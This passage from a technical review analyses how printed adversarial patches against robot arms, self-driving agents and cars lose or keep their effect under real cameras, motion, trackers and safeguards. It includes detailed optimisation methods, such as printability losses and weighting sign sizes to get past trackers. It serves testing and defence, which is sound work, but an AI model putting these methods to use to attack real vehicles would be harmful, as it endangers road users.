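EOT fails when the robot meets conditions outside the range used in optimisation. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked vision-language-action models with printed patches and found that large arm movements caused some of the attack's failures. Those movements produced camera images unlike any the optimiser had used.

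Widening the range makes a pattern less effective in any one situation, because it must work in more of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on 24 simulated aerial images with a segmentation model, which labels each pixel by object type. When they optimised a separate decal for each image, the model failed to find the vehicle in all 24, even with the decal limited to printable colours. A single decal optimised for many vehicles and views succeeded on 14 of the 24 images with unrestricted colours and on 10 with printable ones. An attack's success on the single camera frame it was fitted to is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a moving robot.

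Choosing the order of the samples can recover some of the lost strength. Lee and colleagues start with distant views, where only coarse shapes are visible, and gradually move to close ones, where fine detail matters. In simulation, this schedule made the arm miss its target in 82% of runs, compared with 75% when they sampled all distances throughout and 69% when they started with close views.

An average success rate can also hide a condition in which the pattern never works. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of simulated runs because it always works under four of five kinds of lighting and never under the fifth. In a laboratory with constant lighting, it will then succeed either 100% or 0% of the time, and neither result means the simulator was wrong.

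Another approach is to optimise the patch for the conditions that weaken it most. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* uses an adjustable simulation of a camera's image processor, and alternates between changing the patch to strengthen the attack and changing the simulated camera's settings to weaken it. In the demonstration, the finished patch hid people from a detector with all six cameras and phones, while an older patch worked with only one.

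*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) exploited small differences in optics and processing to attack individual camera types. A pattern that fails with one camera may therefore work with another, so tests should use the same camera model and settings as the deployed robot.

### Colour calibration and printability

Colour calibration measures how colours change when printed and photographed, rather than relying on assumptions about printing. Researchers print a chart of known colours, photograph it with the robot's camera, and fit a function that converts requested colours into recorded ones. During the search, the program applies this function to the pattern before placing it in the image. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a third-order polynomial. Huang and colleagues train a small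 neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

Both functions convert each colour separately, regardless of where it appears on the panel, so they can't represent a highlight in one corner. They also hold only for the printer, paper, lighting and camera settings that produced the photograph. If sunlight replaces the lamp, the correction may make the colours worse.

Calibration also requires photographs from the robot's camera or a similar one in the same place, which an outside attacker may not have. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume the attacker has them. Their evidence for the method is that calibrated images look more like real ones. This doesn't show how much calibration raises the attack success rate, which they could measure by running the same attack with and without it.

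A *printability penalty* does a different job. It keeps the optimiser away from colours that the printer can't make. One version that Shrestha and colleagues use is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{print}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\;\min_k \Delta E(\delta_i, c_k) - t\Big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ in the pattern, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the printable colours, $\Delta E$ is the perceived difference between two colours, and $t$ is a tolerance. The penalty is zero when every pixel is close to some printable colour. The optimiser subtracts it from the attack score, so an unprintable colour has to add enough to the attack to be worth its cost.

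The idea comes from Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Shrestha and colleagues point out that later work usually takes the list of printable colours from a generic reference set, which may not match the printer in use. They built their list from the scanned chart and made the program replace each colour with the nearest printable one. The median distance from the decal's colours to the nearest printable one was 8.0 with the usual evenly spaced colours and zero with the measured list. The chart corrects for the printer but not for the room's lighting or the robot's camera, because a scanner has its own lamp and sensor.

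A penalty on *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, removes fine detail that ink and lenses would blur anyway. When Huang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 100, the share of fine detail in the patch fell from 28% to 0.4%. They report that the attack still worked.

Restricting a pattern too heavily can make the attack much less effective. Shrestha and colleagues compared an unrestricted 1.2 m decal with one that had to be coarse, smooth, printable and similar to an existing cargo design. The restrictions cut the number of values the optimiser could adjust from 196,608 to 378, and success against one segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. Some of the loss probably comes from the requirement to resemble the cargo design, which serves as camouflage and doesn't affect whether the pattern survives printing.

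### Putting the pattern into the image

The search also needs to know where each part of the pattern lands in the camera image. For a flat panel, a *homography* gives the answer. It maps a point $(u,v)$ on the pattern to a point $(x,y)$ in the image:

$$\lambda\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix} = H\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix},$$

where $H$ is a matrix of three rows and three columns and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The positions of the panel's four corners in the image are enough to calculate $H$. With a fixed camera and panel, one matrix serves the whole run, while a moving camera needs a new one for every frame. The mapping is exact for a rigid, flat panel and a lens without distortion, and becomes wrong if the paper curls.

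A homography also does not model objects in front of the panel. Huang and colleagues covered parts of their patches in simulation and attacked three vision-language-action models. Success rates were 9% to 63% with 10% of the patch hidden at the edge, and 0% to 20% with the same area hidden at the centre. A robot's own gripper often passes in front of the table, so a tester should include the gripper in the simulated images.

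Solid objects need *differentiable rendering*, which draws a three-dimensional object and also computes how each image pixel depends on the object's texture. Lee and colleagues use a mask to paste the object's differentiable rendering, $I_{\text{diff}}$, over the simulator's image, $I_{\text{sim}}$:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = (1-M)\odot I_{\text{sim}} + M\odot I_{\text{diff}}.$$

$M$ is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The gradient reaches the texture only through $I_{\text{diff}}$.

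The method assumes that both renderers use the same camera position, lighting and obstructions. If these differ, the object may look brighter than its surroundings or lack a shadow, and the optimiser may find a texture that works only because of that mismatch. A simple check is to load the finished texture into the ordinary simulator and run the attack again. Lee and colleagues ran all their simulated evaluations this way. A texture that still works doesn't depend on the object being pasted into the image, though it may depend on the simulator's own materials and lighting.

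A surrogate scene avoids the seam between two renderers by learning the background from photographs. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues walked through the room with a phone, then mounted it on the car to capture the views the car would have while driving. Software worked out the camera position for each image. They then fitted a *neural radiance field*, a model that assigns a density $\sigma$ and a colour $c$ to every point in space. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera position $x$ in direction $\omega$ and adds up the colours along it:

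$$I(x,\omega) = \int_0^T \sigma(x+t\omega)\,\exp\!\Big(-\!\int_0^t \sigma(x+s\omega)\,ds\Big)\,c(x+t\omega,-\omega)\,dt.$$

The exponential is the share of light that gets past everything in front of the point, so a wall hides what is behind it. The whole expression is differentiable. The team added the adversarial object as a second radiance field and blended the two fields by opacity and depth along each ray.

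This approach assumes that the room still looks as it did in the photographs. The model stores the lamps' effect as part of the surfaces' colour, so the scene no longer matches the room if a lamp is moved, and an added object neither receives the room's light nor casts a shadow. The team also made the object's colour the same from every viewing direction, so it cannot look glossy. Areas covered by few photographs come out blurred or distorted.

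Their tests in the CARLA driving simulator give some idea of how much an attack weakens when the surrogate is imperfect. They photographed a CARLA intersection with the virtual camera, built a surrogate from the images, optimised textures in it and moved them back into CARLA. On three routes, the textures kept 45%, 28% and 30% of the cross-track error they had added in the surrogate. The team attributes the loss mainly to visual imperfections. When they instead used a differentiable renderer to draw the objects directly over CARLA's images, the total errors were 1,647, 1,727 and 3,397, compared with 1,702, 2,101 and 2,240 for the transferred textures. Learning the scene from photographs therefore had no clear advantage in CARLA, where an accurate renderer already existed, but it is useful for real rooms, which have no such renderer.

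Two other choices helped the attack on the real car. Because the effect sometimes depended strongly on where the car started, the team optimised over several random starting poses at once, which is a form of EOT. They had also trained the driving policy on 12,000 images from the surrogate scene and 9,584 real ones. A policy trained without surrogate images might fail in the surrogate because the scene looks unfamiliar, and a tester could mistake that for a successful attack. Running the policy in the surrogate without the attack would reveal the problem.

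### Measuring one factor at a time

Several studies have isolated a single factor. Most of them used simulated images and perception models that weren't controlling a robot, so their results are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting a robot's failure rate.

Restricting an attack to printable colours doesn't always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues optimised three decals with evenly spaced colours and three with their printer's measured colours, keeping 17 other settings the same. Against the segmentation model DeepLabv3, the printable decals had an average success rate of 78%, compared with 66% for the others. Against CLIPSeg, a model that finds objects from a text description, they averaged 43%, compared with 55%. Neither kind did much better than an unoptimised decal of the same size against four object detectors.

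Further tests didn't support the team's initial suspicion that a small, muted set of colours steers the optimiser towards robust patterns. Three sets of eight colours with similar lightness and vividness but different hues gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against the same model. The hues a printer can produce may therefore matter more than their vividness. All these scores come from simulated images, so they measure the effect of restricting the colours, not how well an unrestricted pattern works after printing.

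Viewpoint had a much larger effect than lighting. For the printable decal and one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, the success rates were as follows:

| Factor | Best condition for the attack | Worst condition for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, seen from nearly straight above | 69% at 19 to 30 m | 4% at 50 to 63 m |
| Angle from straight above | 29% below 10 degrees | 0% above 60 degrees |
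| Time of day | 17% in the morning | 11% in the evening |

With this camera, the two-metre decal spans 47 to 75 pixels in the lowest altitude band and 23 to 28 in the highest, about the size of the 30 cm panel at 2 m in the earlier example. An unoptimised decal had almost no effect at any altitude, so the decline comes from the pattern, not from the vehicle becoming harder to find. The effect of angle is less clear because the team optimised the decal only for views within eight degrees of straight above. At steeper angles, the decal covered fewer pixels and was also seen from views that the search had not included.

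For printed patches on people, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) likewise reports the strongest results at 1 to 1.5 m and from directly in front, based on 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that a solid object loses less effectiveness at oblique angles than a flat patch.

They also tested lighting and sensor noise separately. The simulated arm missed its target in 81% of attacked runs under normal conditions, 72% in dim light, 85% in bright light and 80% with added noise. These rates include any failures that would have happened without the attack. On the real arm, steady dim or bright light gave failure rates of 67% to 73% in one of the two test scenes, but light that changed during the run lowered the rate to 50%. Varying the light level only between simulated runs may not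 prepare a pattern for flicker or moving shadows during a run.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested the complete chain with printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles, scaling the camera distance to match the simulated altitudes. The attack failed in all 21 photographs taken within the simulated range. Even if the 21 photographs were independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be 13.3%, just above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test can't distinguish complete failure from perfect transfer. The photographs came from only seven camera poses, and counting each pose as one trial raises the limit to 35%.

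## What motion, control and the rest of the system do to an attack

An adversarial pattern that still works after being printed and photographed changes only the policy's output. Whether the robot fails depends on how long the wrong outputs last and how the hardware and other software respond to them. A simulator with perfect images can still model these factors incorrectly.

### How steering errors add up

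The *kinematic car model* is the simplest description of how steering moves a car, and it assumes that the tyres never slip. If $y$ is the car's sideways distance from the middle of a straight track, $\theta$ its heading relative to the track, $v$ its speed, $L$ the distance between its axles and $\delta$ the angle of its front wheels, then

$$\dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta.$$

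The Donkey Car of Stocco and colleagues drove at up to 1.4 metres per second and processed 21 frames a second. Its track was 52 cm wide, so a car in the middle had 26 cm on either side. Assume that the axles are 17 cm apart and that an attack adds a constant 5 degrees to the steering angle. The car then follows a circle, and its sideways distance after time $t$ is

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}\left[1-\cos\!\left(\frac{v\,t\tan\delta}{L}\right)\right].$$

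It reaches 26 cm after about 0.7 seconds, or 15 frames.

| Frames with the error | Heading error | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 degrees | 0.1 cm |
| 5 | 10 degrees | 3 cm |
| 10 | 20 degrees | 11 cm |
| 15 | 29 degrees | 25 cm |

One wrong frame moves the car sideways by a millimetre. If the error continues, the distance grows roughly with the square of the time, because the car keeps turning and so moves sideways faster and faster.

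If the pattern is in view for only five frames, the car ends up 3 cm from the middle of the track and points 10 degrees away from the track's direction. If the policy then holds the wheels straight, the car leaves the track about a second later. If it steers back by 5 degrees, the car is parallel to the track again after five more frames, about 6 cm from the middle. A policy may recover poorly if its training data included few examples of recovery. Stocco and colleagues trained theirs on laps in which a human driver tried to stay near the centre line, though they also shifted some images artificially to add variety.

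The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the 5-degree error switched between left and right on every frame, the car would drift less than 2 cm in 15 frames, compared with 25 cm for the constant error. Both attacks cause a 5-degree error on every frame, so they would score the same in a test on single images.

### How the hardware changes the outcome

A low control rate makes each wrong output last longer. At seven frames a second instead of 21, one wrong frame would turn the example car by 6 degrees instead of 2, and the policy would have fewer chances to correct the error. But a low rate can weaken an attack too, because a pattern in view for a tenth of a second would fall between two frames on about 30% of passes.

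Delay between the image and the wheels' response can also weaken or strengthen an attack. A delay of 0.1 seconds shifts every action 14 cm along the track, so a pattern meant to cause a wrong turn at the start of a bend may take effect too late. But a car that is already 10 degrees off course also drifts another 2.4 cm before a correction reaches the wheels. Because the policy is then correcting for a position the car has left, the car can start to swing from side to side.

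Actuator limits mostly weaken large, brief errors. The Donkey Car's wheels turn by at most 25 degrees. Holding that angle for one frame would turn the car by about 10 degrees if the wheels got there instantly. If the steering motor moves them at 200 degrees a second, they reach only about 10 degrees before the next command, and the car turns by about 4 degrees, including the time the wheels need to straighten. The same limit also slows emergency corrections, and it doesn't reduce the constant 5-degree error, which the motor can easily produce.

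Smoothing gives limited protection. If the software averages the last five steering commands, a single command of 25 degrees becomes five commands of 5 degrees, and the car still ends up about 10 degrees off course. But the error arrives gradually, so the policy can start to counter it. Taking the median of the last five commands would remove one or two wrong ones, but an error lasting five frames would pass through at full strength, two frames late. Smoothing also delays the policy's correction. Even so, *When Robots Obey the Patch* lists smoothing among the reasons to expect weaker attacks on real robot arms.

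Many vision-language-action models plan several actions from each image and carry them all out before using another image. Suppose the example car planned ten frames ahead, and a pattern was in view for five frames. The policy would take no image during that time on half the passes, so the pattern would have no effect. All ten actions could be wrong on the other half, which would put the car 11 cm off instead of 3 cm. The average number of wrong actions is still five, but the results vary much more from run to run. A simulation that replans on every frame would not show this variation or the larger worst-case error.

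Low friction weakens an attack that demands a sharp turn, because the tyres slide and the car turns less than commanded. It strengthens an attack that demands only a gentle turn, because the car can still make that turn but slides when it tries to correct sharply. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can supply a sideways acceleration of about 2.9 m/s². The 5-degree error requires only 1 m/s², but a correction at the full 25 degrees requires 5.4 m/s².

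*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations at different levels of road friction of OpenPilot, which steers and brakes production cars under a driver's supervision. On a dry road, the driver and the automatic safeguards prevented 47% of the accidents that steering attacks would have caused. They prevented 44% with a quarter of the friction removed, 46% with half removed, and 18% with three quarters removed, which is roughly an icy road.

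A weak battery slows the car. In the kinematic model, speed doesn't affect how far the car strays over a given stretch of track, because a slower car turns more slowly but for longer. Lower speed does give the policy more frames per metre in which to recover, which should weaken a brief attack. But on the real Donkey Car, low voltage also made the driving worse, which would make a failure more likely with or without an attack.

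These effects make up the dynamics gap, and a tester can measure much of it without an adversarial pattern. For example, the tester can use software to add the same fixed steering error to the simulated and real cars for the same number of frames, then compare their paths. If the paths differ, the cause is how the cars move or recover, not how a pattern looks to the camera. Comparing only the steering commands isn't enough, since Stocco and colleagues found similar commands but different paths in their two settings.

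### When tracking corrects the detector

Many full-size vehicles use one network to detect objects and other software to track them, plan a path and control the vehicle, instead of turning an image directly into a steering angle. A *model-level failure* is a wrong output from the network, such as a missed stop sign, and a *system-level failure* is wrong behaviour by the vehicle, such as driving past the sign.

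An attack that hides an object must first get past the tracker, which typically starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software requires six misses. If an attack hides a sign in 70% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.7⁶, or 12%. For the 40 misses that one research tracker requires, the chance is practically zero.

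Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors make a car run them. They printed stop signs from three published attacks, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, along the path a passing car would take. Then they measured how often four object detectors found the signs at each distance. In a driving simulator, they randomly removed detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. It never ran the stop sign, although the attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames.

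The 71% figure overstates the attack's strength. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. Across the same ranges, it missed the unaltered sign in an average of 66% of frames, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Reporting that baseline alongside the success rate could have made this clear from the detector's results alone.

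The distance at which the attack works also matters. A car at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is about 20 metres at 35 mph and 6 m/s². To cause a violation, the attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than that. Against one detector, an attack that hid the sign in 53% of frames overall hid it in only 10% of those taken at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

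The team then redesigned the attacks to suit the vehicle. Earlier attackers had given every sign size equal weight when optimising their patterns. But a sign looks small for most of a car's approach and grows quickly at the end, so at constant speed the number of frames at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. The team weighted the sizes by this distribution and concentrated on the distances where hiding the sign could still prevent a stop. Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the speed and the detector. The original result therefore shows that the earlier attacks were badly suited to a moving car, and it is not evidence that the car was safe.

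The result also depended on how hard the simulated car braked. At 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and so had to start braking farther away, the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

The simulation probably made hiding attacks look somewhat weaker than they are, because it removed each detection independently. In real video, consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. The long runs of misses that delete a track would then be more common in real video than in the simulation.

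### How long the pattern stays in view

An attack that makes a car detect something that isn't there also needs time to work if the car slows gradually. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put a pattern resembling a red flower on the shirts of simulated pedestrians in CARLA to make a driving agent detect a stop sign. One pedestrian with the pattern raised the number of stop-sign detections from 10 to 18 per run but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still, with half the pattern each, didn't stop it either. When the two walked alongside the car and kept the pattern in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

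The optimised part of the pattern may have contributed little. The car stopped in three of ten runs with a picture of the flower that had no adversarial change, and in one of ten with plain shirts. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the five stops with the adversarial pattern from the three with the unaltered flower. The comparison between standing and walking pedestrians is more convincing, because the car never stopped for a standing pedestrian in any of the seven shirt designs.

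*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack with much longer exposure. A vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays patches on its rear, which its software changes as the victim responds. In simulation, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker corrects errors in a closed loop, as the victim does, so small differences in motion matter less than they would for a fixed poster.

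### When other software overrules the model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025), Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested attacks on complete driving agents, including the rules and controllers that surround the neural network. They chose three open-source agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from a public CARLA competition and did not change their code. They assumed that the attacker knew the weights of each agent's neural network but not the rest of its software. They drove each agent through two places in a simulated town to collect images, optimised patches on those images, and inserted the patches into the simulator. Without a patch, all three agents drove both routes without a fault.

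Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents. The result with TCP was the same in each of three repeats. A patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did one optimised without allowing for how the simulator's lighting changes colours. To get the colours right, the team also had to switch off realistic lighting on the patch, so the result is weak evidence of how a printed version would look outdoors.

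At first, patches meant to steer the car failed. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network plan a path to the left, but the car kept going straight. TCP and NEAT compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on their route. If the two directions differ too much, the agent ignores the network and steers towards the GPS point. A *PID controller*, which calculates a command from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, then converts the planned path into steering.

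The team switched these rules off to find out which part had blocked the attack. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still didn't, probably because its controller damped the change the patch caused. When the researchers skipped the patch and set the planned direction to a constant left turn, both agents stayed in their lanes with the rules on and left them with the rules off. NEAT's controller therefore lets a strong, lasting error through, so NEAT's resistance to the patch doesn't mean it would resist every steering attack.

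Wong and colleagues report that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the town's locations. Elsewhere, an attacker who knew the rule could try to keep the planned path just within the difference the rule permits. The patches in the study weren't optimised to do this, so their failure is weak evidence about the worst case. The rule also requires a route and a trustworthy GPS signal, which a small car that follows a line on the floor doesn't have.

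Systems that only keep a car in its lane may have no such check. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Sato and colleagues, whose road-surface patches made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could have reacted.

### When other sensors help

A second sensor protects the car only if its data can outweigh the camera's. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two CARLA agents that also use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Their strongest attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. When every frame was blurred, the score of one agent, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 0.1, although its lidar worked normally.

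Even occasional blur caused crashes. Transfuser scored 18 with blur on every fourth frame and 36 with blur on every eleventh, or about twice a second. The competition multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, so 36 corresponds to two such collisions on a 1.1-kilometre route. Yet the car's average distance from the lane centre was the same as in the clean run. A policy can steer back after a brief error, but if the blur comes when the car has to brake, it may not have time to recover.

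The second agent, Interfuser, has a safety controller that restricts its actions. It scored 74 in its clean run and 70 under the same occasional blur. The clean score was low because Interfuser drove cautiously and ran out of time before finishing the route. Under some other attacks, it finished and scored 100. Such differences on a single route are partly chance and don't mean that an attack improved the driving.

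Emergency braking is a clearer example, because Chen and colleagues tested it with and without its own sensor. They directly changed OpenPilot's estimates of the distance to the car ahead and of the road's curve, rather than rendering patches, and used error sizes that earlier patch attacks had achieved. Without safeguards, all 360 simulated drives ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 drives without an attack. Because the team injected only errors from successful patches, the 100% accident rate doesn't measure how often an actual patch would succeed.

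| Safeguard | Accidents prevented: false distance | Accidents prevented: false curve |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked camera data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% |

Braking with a separate sensor stopped every collision with the car ahead but couldn't keep a car in its lane. A driver who reacted faster helped more with steering attacks, and one with a reaction time of one second prevented 78% of the accidents. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When the attack changed both estimates, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with emergency braking and limits on the car's commands prevented only 50% to 52%. The team blames emergency braking, which overrode the driver's steering.

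### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving, but a test on one car can't establish how common the weakness is. A larger test, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, had far less success with signs meant to be invisible to a car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed-limit signs, and optimised each against two publicly available detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. They drove past the printed signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations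 of attack and car function, three times each.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors other than the ones they were optimised against. However, with only three runs per combination, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 56% (Wilson interval), so the evidence that such attacks rarely transfer comes from the 30 combinations taken together.

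The researchers suspected that the cars were storing the signs they had detected. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To defeat such a car, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If the approach contains $m$ such moments and the attack works independently at each with probability $f$, the chances of success are

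$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding attacks succeed 3% of the time and appearing attacks 97%. Per-frame success rates therefore overstate the danger of hiding attacks on these cars and understate the danger of false signs. When the team applied a version of the formula to its own outdoor measurements, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 57% to 7%, even against the detector it was optimised for.

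Storing signs can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car that didn't store them resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car fooled did store them. Another likely reason is that the patterns came from public detectors, which may differ considerably from the ones in the cars. An attacker who could optimise against a car's own detector might do much better.

The low speed also made the attacks harder. From 50 metres away, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working in each second and must work throughout the approach, it succeeds in about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. The 6.7% figure may therefore understate how often hiding attacks would succeed in ordinary traffic. It also applies only to hiding attacks, because the team did not test false signs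 on the four cars.

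## Small robot cars shown simulator-made patterns

On a small research car, testers can train the policy themselves and optimise the pattern against its exact weights. If the pattern then fails, the likely causes are how the camera records it and how the car moves. When a pattern fails on a commercial car, outsiders can't tell whether real-world conditions made it fail or whether they had optimised it for the wrong network.

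### The RACECAR/J experiment

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues trained their steering policy to imitate an ordinary controller, which steered the car around the taped square using its exact position from motion-capture cameras. The policy learned to give the same commands from the camera image alone. The team used DAgger, a method in which the policy drives, the controller supplies the correct action for each situation the policy gets into, and these corrections are added to the training data. The policy also practiced recovering from random distances off the line. Without such practice, almost any disturbance could send a car off the track, making a weak attack look strong.

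The car's camera took 10 frames a second. A remote computer ran the policy and sent the steering commands back wirelessly. The simulated car drove at a fixed speed, so the attack could affect only its steering.

The team optimised the simulated cube's colours five times, starting from a different random set each time, to produce five textures. As a control, they drew random textures with about the same spread of colour values as the optimised ones.

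They then tested both kinds on the real car, first by digital injection and then on the 27-inch monitor. The texture filled only a square, at most 34 cm wide, in the middle of the screen.

### What changed at each step

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total cross-track error over five textures. On a clean run, the real car's total was 48.

| Setting | Random textures | Optimised textures | Optimised minus clean run |
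|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate scene | 34 ± 4 | 157 ± 1 | 109 |
| Real car, injected into the camera feed | 46 ± 3 | 248 ± 72 | 200 |
| Real car, shown on a monitor | 47 ± 3 | 76 ± 48 | 28 |

Excess error rose from 109 in the surrogate scene to 200 in the injected test. Showing the texture on a monitor instead of injecting it cut that excess by 86%, to about 28. The surrogate result was therefore too low for the injected attack and too high for the displayed one.

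The 109 is approximate because the team reports no clean run in the surrogate scene. With random textures, the simulated car's total was 34, compared with 46 or 47 for the real car, so the simulated car seems to have followed the line more closely even when there was no effective attack. Using random textures as the baseline in each setting gives excesses of 123, 202 and 29, which leads to the same conclusion.

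The car's total barely changed when the monitor displayed a random texture, and the car never left the track, so an unfamiliar object at the corner was not enough to disturb it. The optimised colours therefore caused the large errors in the injected test.

The team does not explain why the injected attack was stronger on the real car. Delay may be the reason, because the real car had to wait for each image to reach the computer and for the command to come back. Or the simulated car may have reached some limit, such as its maximum steering angle, which would fit the almost identical totals from the five simulated runs. The measure may also exaggerate the difference. Cross-track error keeps adding up after a car has left the line, so one run that ends far off the track can outweigh several in which the car only wobbles.

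### How much five textures can show

The average is quite uncertain because it comes from only five textures, with a standard deviation of 72. The 95% confidence interval for the mean injected total is 159 to 337, which only just excludes the simulated 157. If the random textures serve as the baseline, the gap between the two excesses (202 and 123) is no longer significant at the 5% level, since a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the attack were equally strong in both settings. The evidence that the surrogate scene understated the injected attack is therefore suggestive but weak.

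The interval for the monitor runs from 16 to 136. It excludes the simulation's 157, which is good evidence that simulation overstated the effect of the displayed attack. But it includes the clean run's 48, so the averages don't show that the displayed textures had any effect.

The average is probably misleading, though. The car's total was rarely much below 45 even when nothing disturbed it, so a standard deviation of 48 around a mean of 76 suggests that one or two large totals pulled the mean up. For example, four totals of 55 and one of 161 would give about these figures. This fits the team's observation that the car occasionally left the track in front of the monitor. A pattern that usually has no effect but sometimes sends a car off the track may be more dangerous than one that always pushes it slightly to the side.

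It would help to know how often the car left the track, but the paper doesn't report this. With one run for each of five optimised and five random textures, even a one-sided test would need at least four exits with the optimised textures against none with the random ones to reach significance at the 5% level. Detecting an average excess of 28 with this much spread would take about 23 textures for 80% power. More textures would still provide little evidence about other cars, because all the runs used the same policy and corner.

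### The same method tested in CARLA

The team's transfers from a surrogate scene to CARLA are partly comparable to the injection test on the real car, because in both cases software drew the attacked objects into the camera images. The textures kept only 28% to 45% of their excess error in CARLA, while the injected textures on the real car reached 183% of their excess error.

The control in CARLA was the best of 50 random textures the team tried in the surrogate scene, a stricter test than a single random pattern. On the right-turn route, this texture raised the total from 1,315 to 2,084 in the surrogate scene but only to 1,476 in CARLA, so random textures also lost most of their effect. Part of the loss may arise because the policy is easier to disturb in the surrogate scene, whatever the pattern.

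The deviation shrank on all three routes when the team optimised colours for the original policy. It didn't always shrink in a later test, when they also optimised the objects' positions and attacked a policy they had retrained to resist such attacks.

| Route | Excess in the surrogate scene | Excess in CARLA | Excess in CARLA, random colours and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 129 | −54 | −84 |
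| Right turn | 1,034 | 1,059 | 333 |
| Left turn | 170 | 455 | 439 |

The optimised attack kept its full strength on the right turn and did far more harm than the random one. It grew stronger in CARLA on the left turn, but the random attack did almost as much harm there, so optimisation can't explain the increase. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 400 on the left turn.

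The team fine-tuned the policy on 24,000 images that contained the adversarial objects. Its totals against the original textures then returned to roughly those of a clean run on all three routes. But the later attack on the right turn shows that a policy can learn to ignore known patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones, so results against old attacks are not enough to judge it. The team did not repeat this test on the real car.

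Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, also optimised a roadside pattern over a whole drive. They tested it only in CarRacing-v0, a simple driving game seen from above, so their results are not evidence of transfer to a robot. The results do illustrate why position matters. The pattern worked less well when the team moved it away from the road and partly out of view. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 time steps also made it less accurate, because the pattern went out of view before the attack ended.

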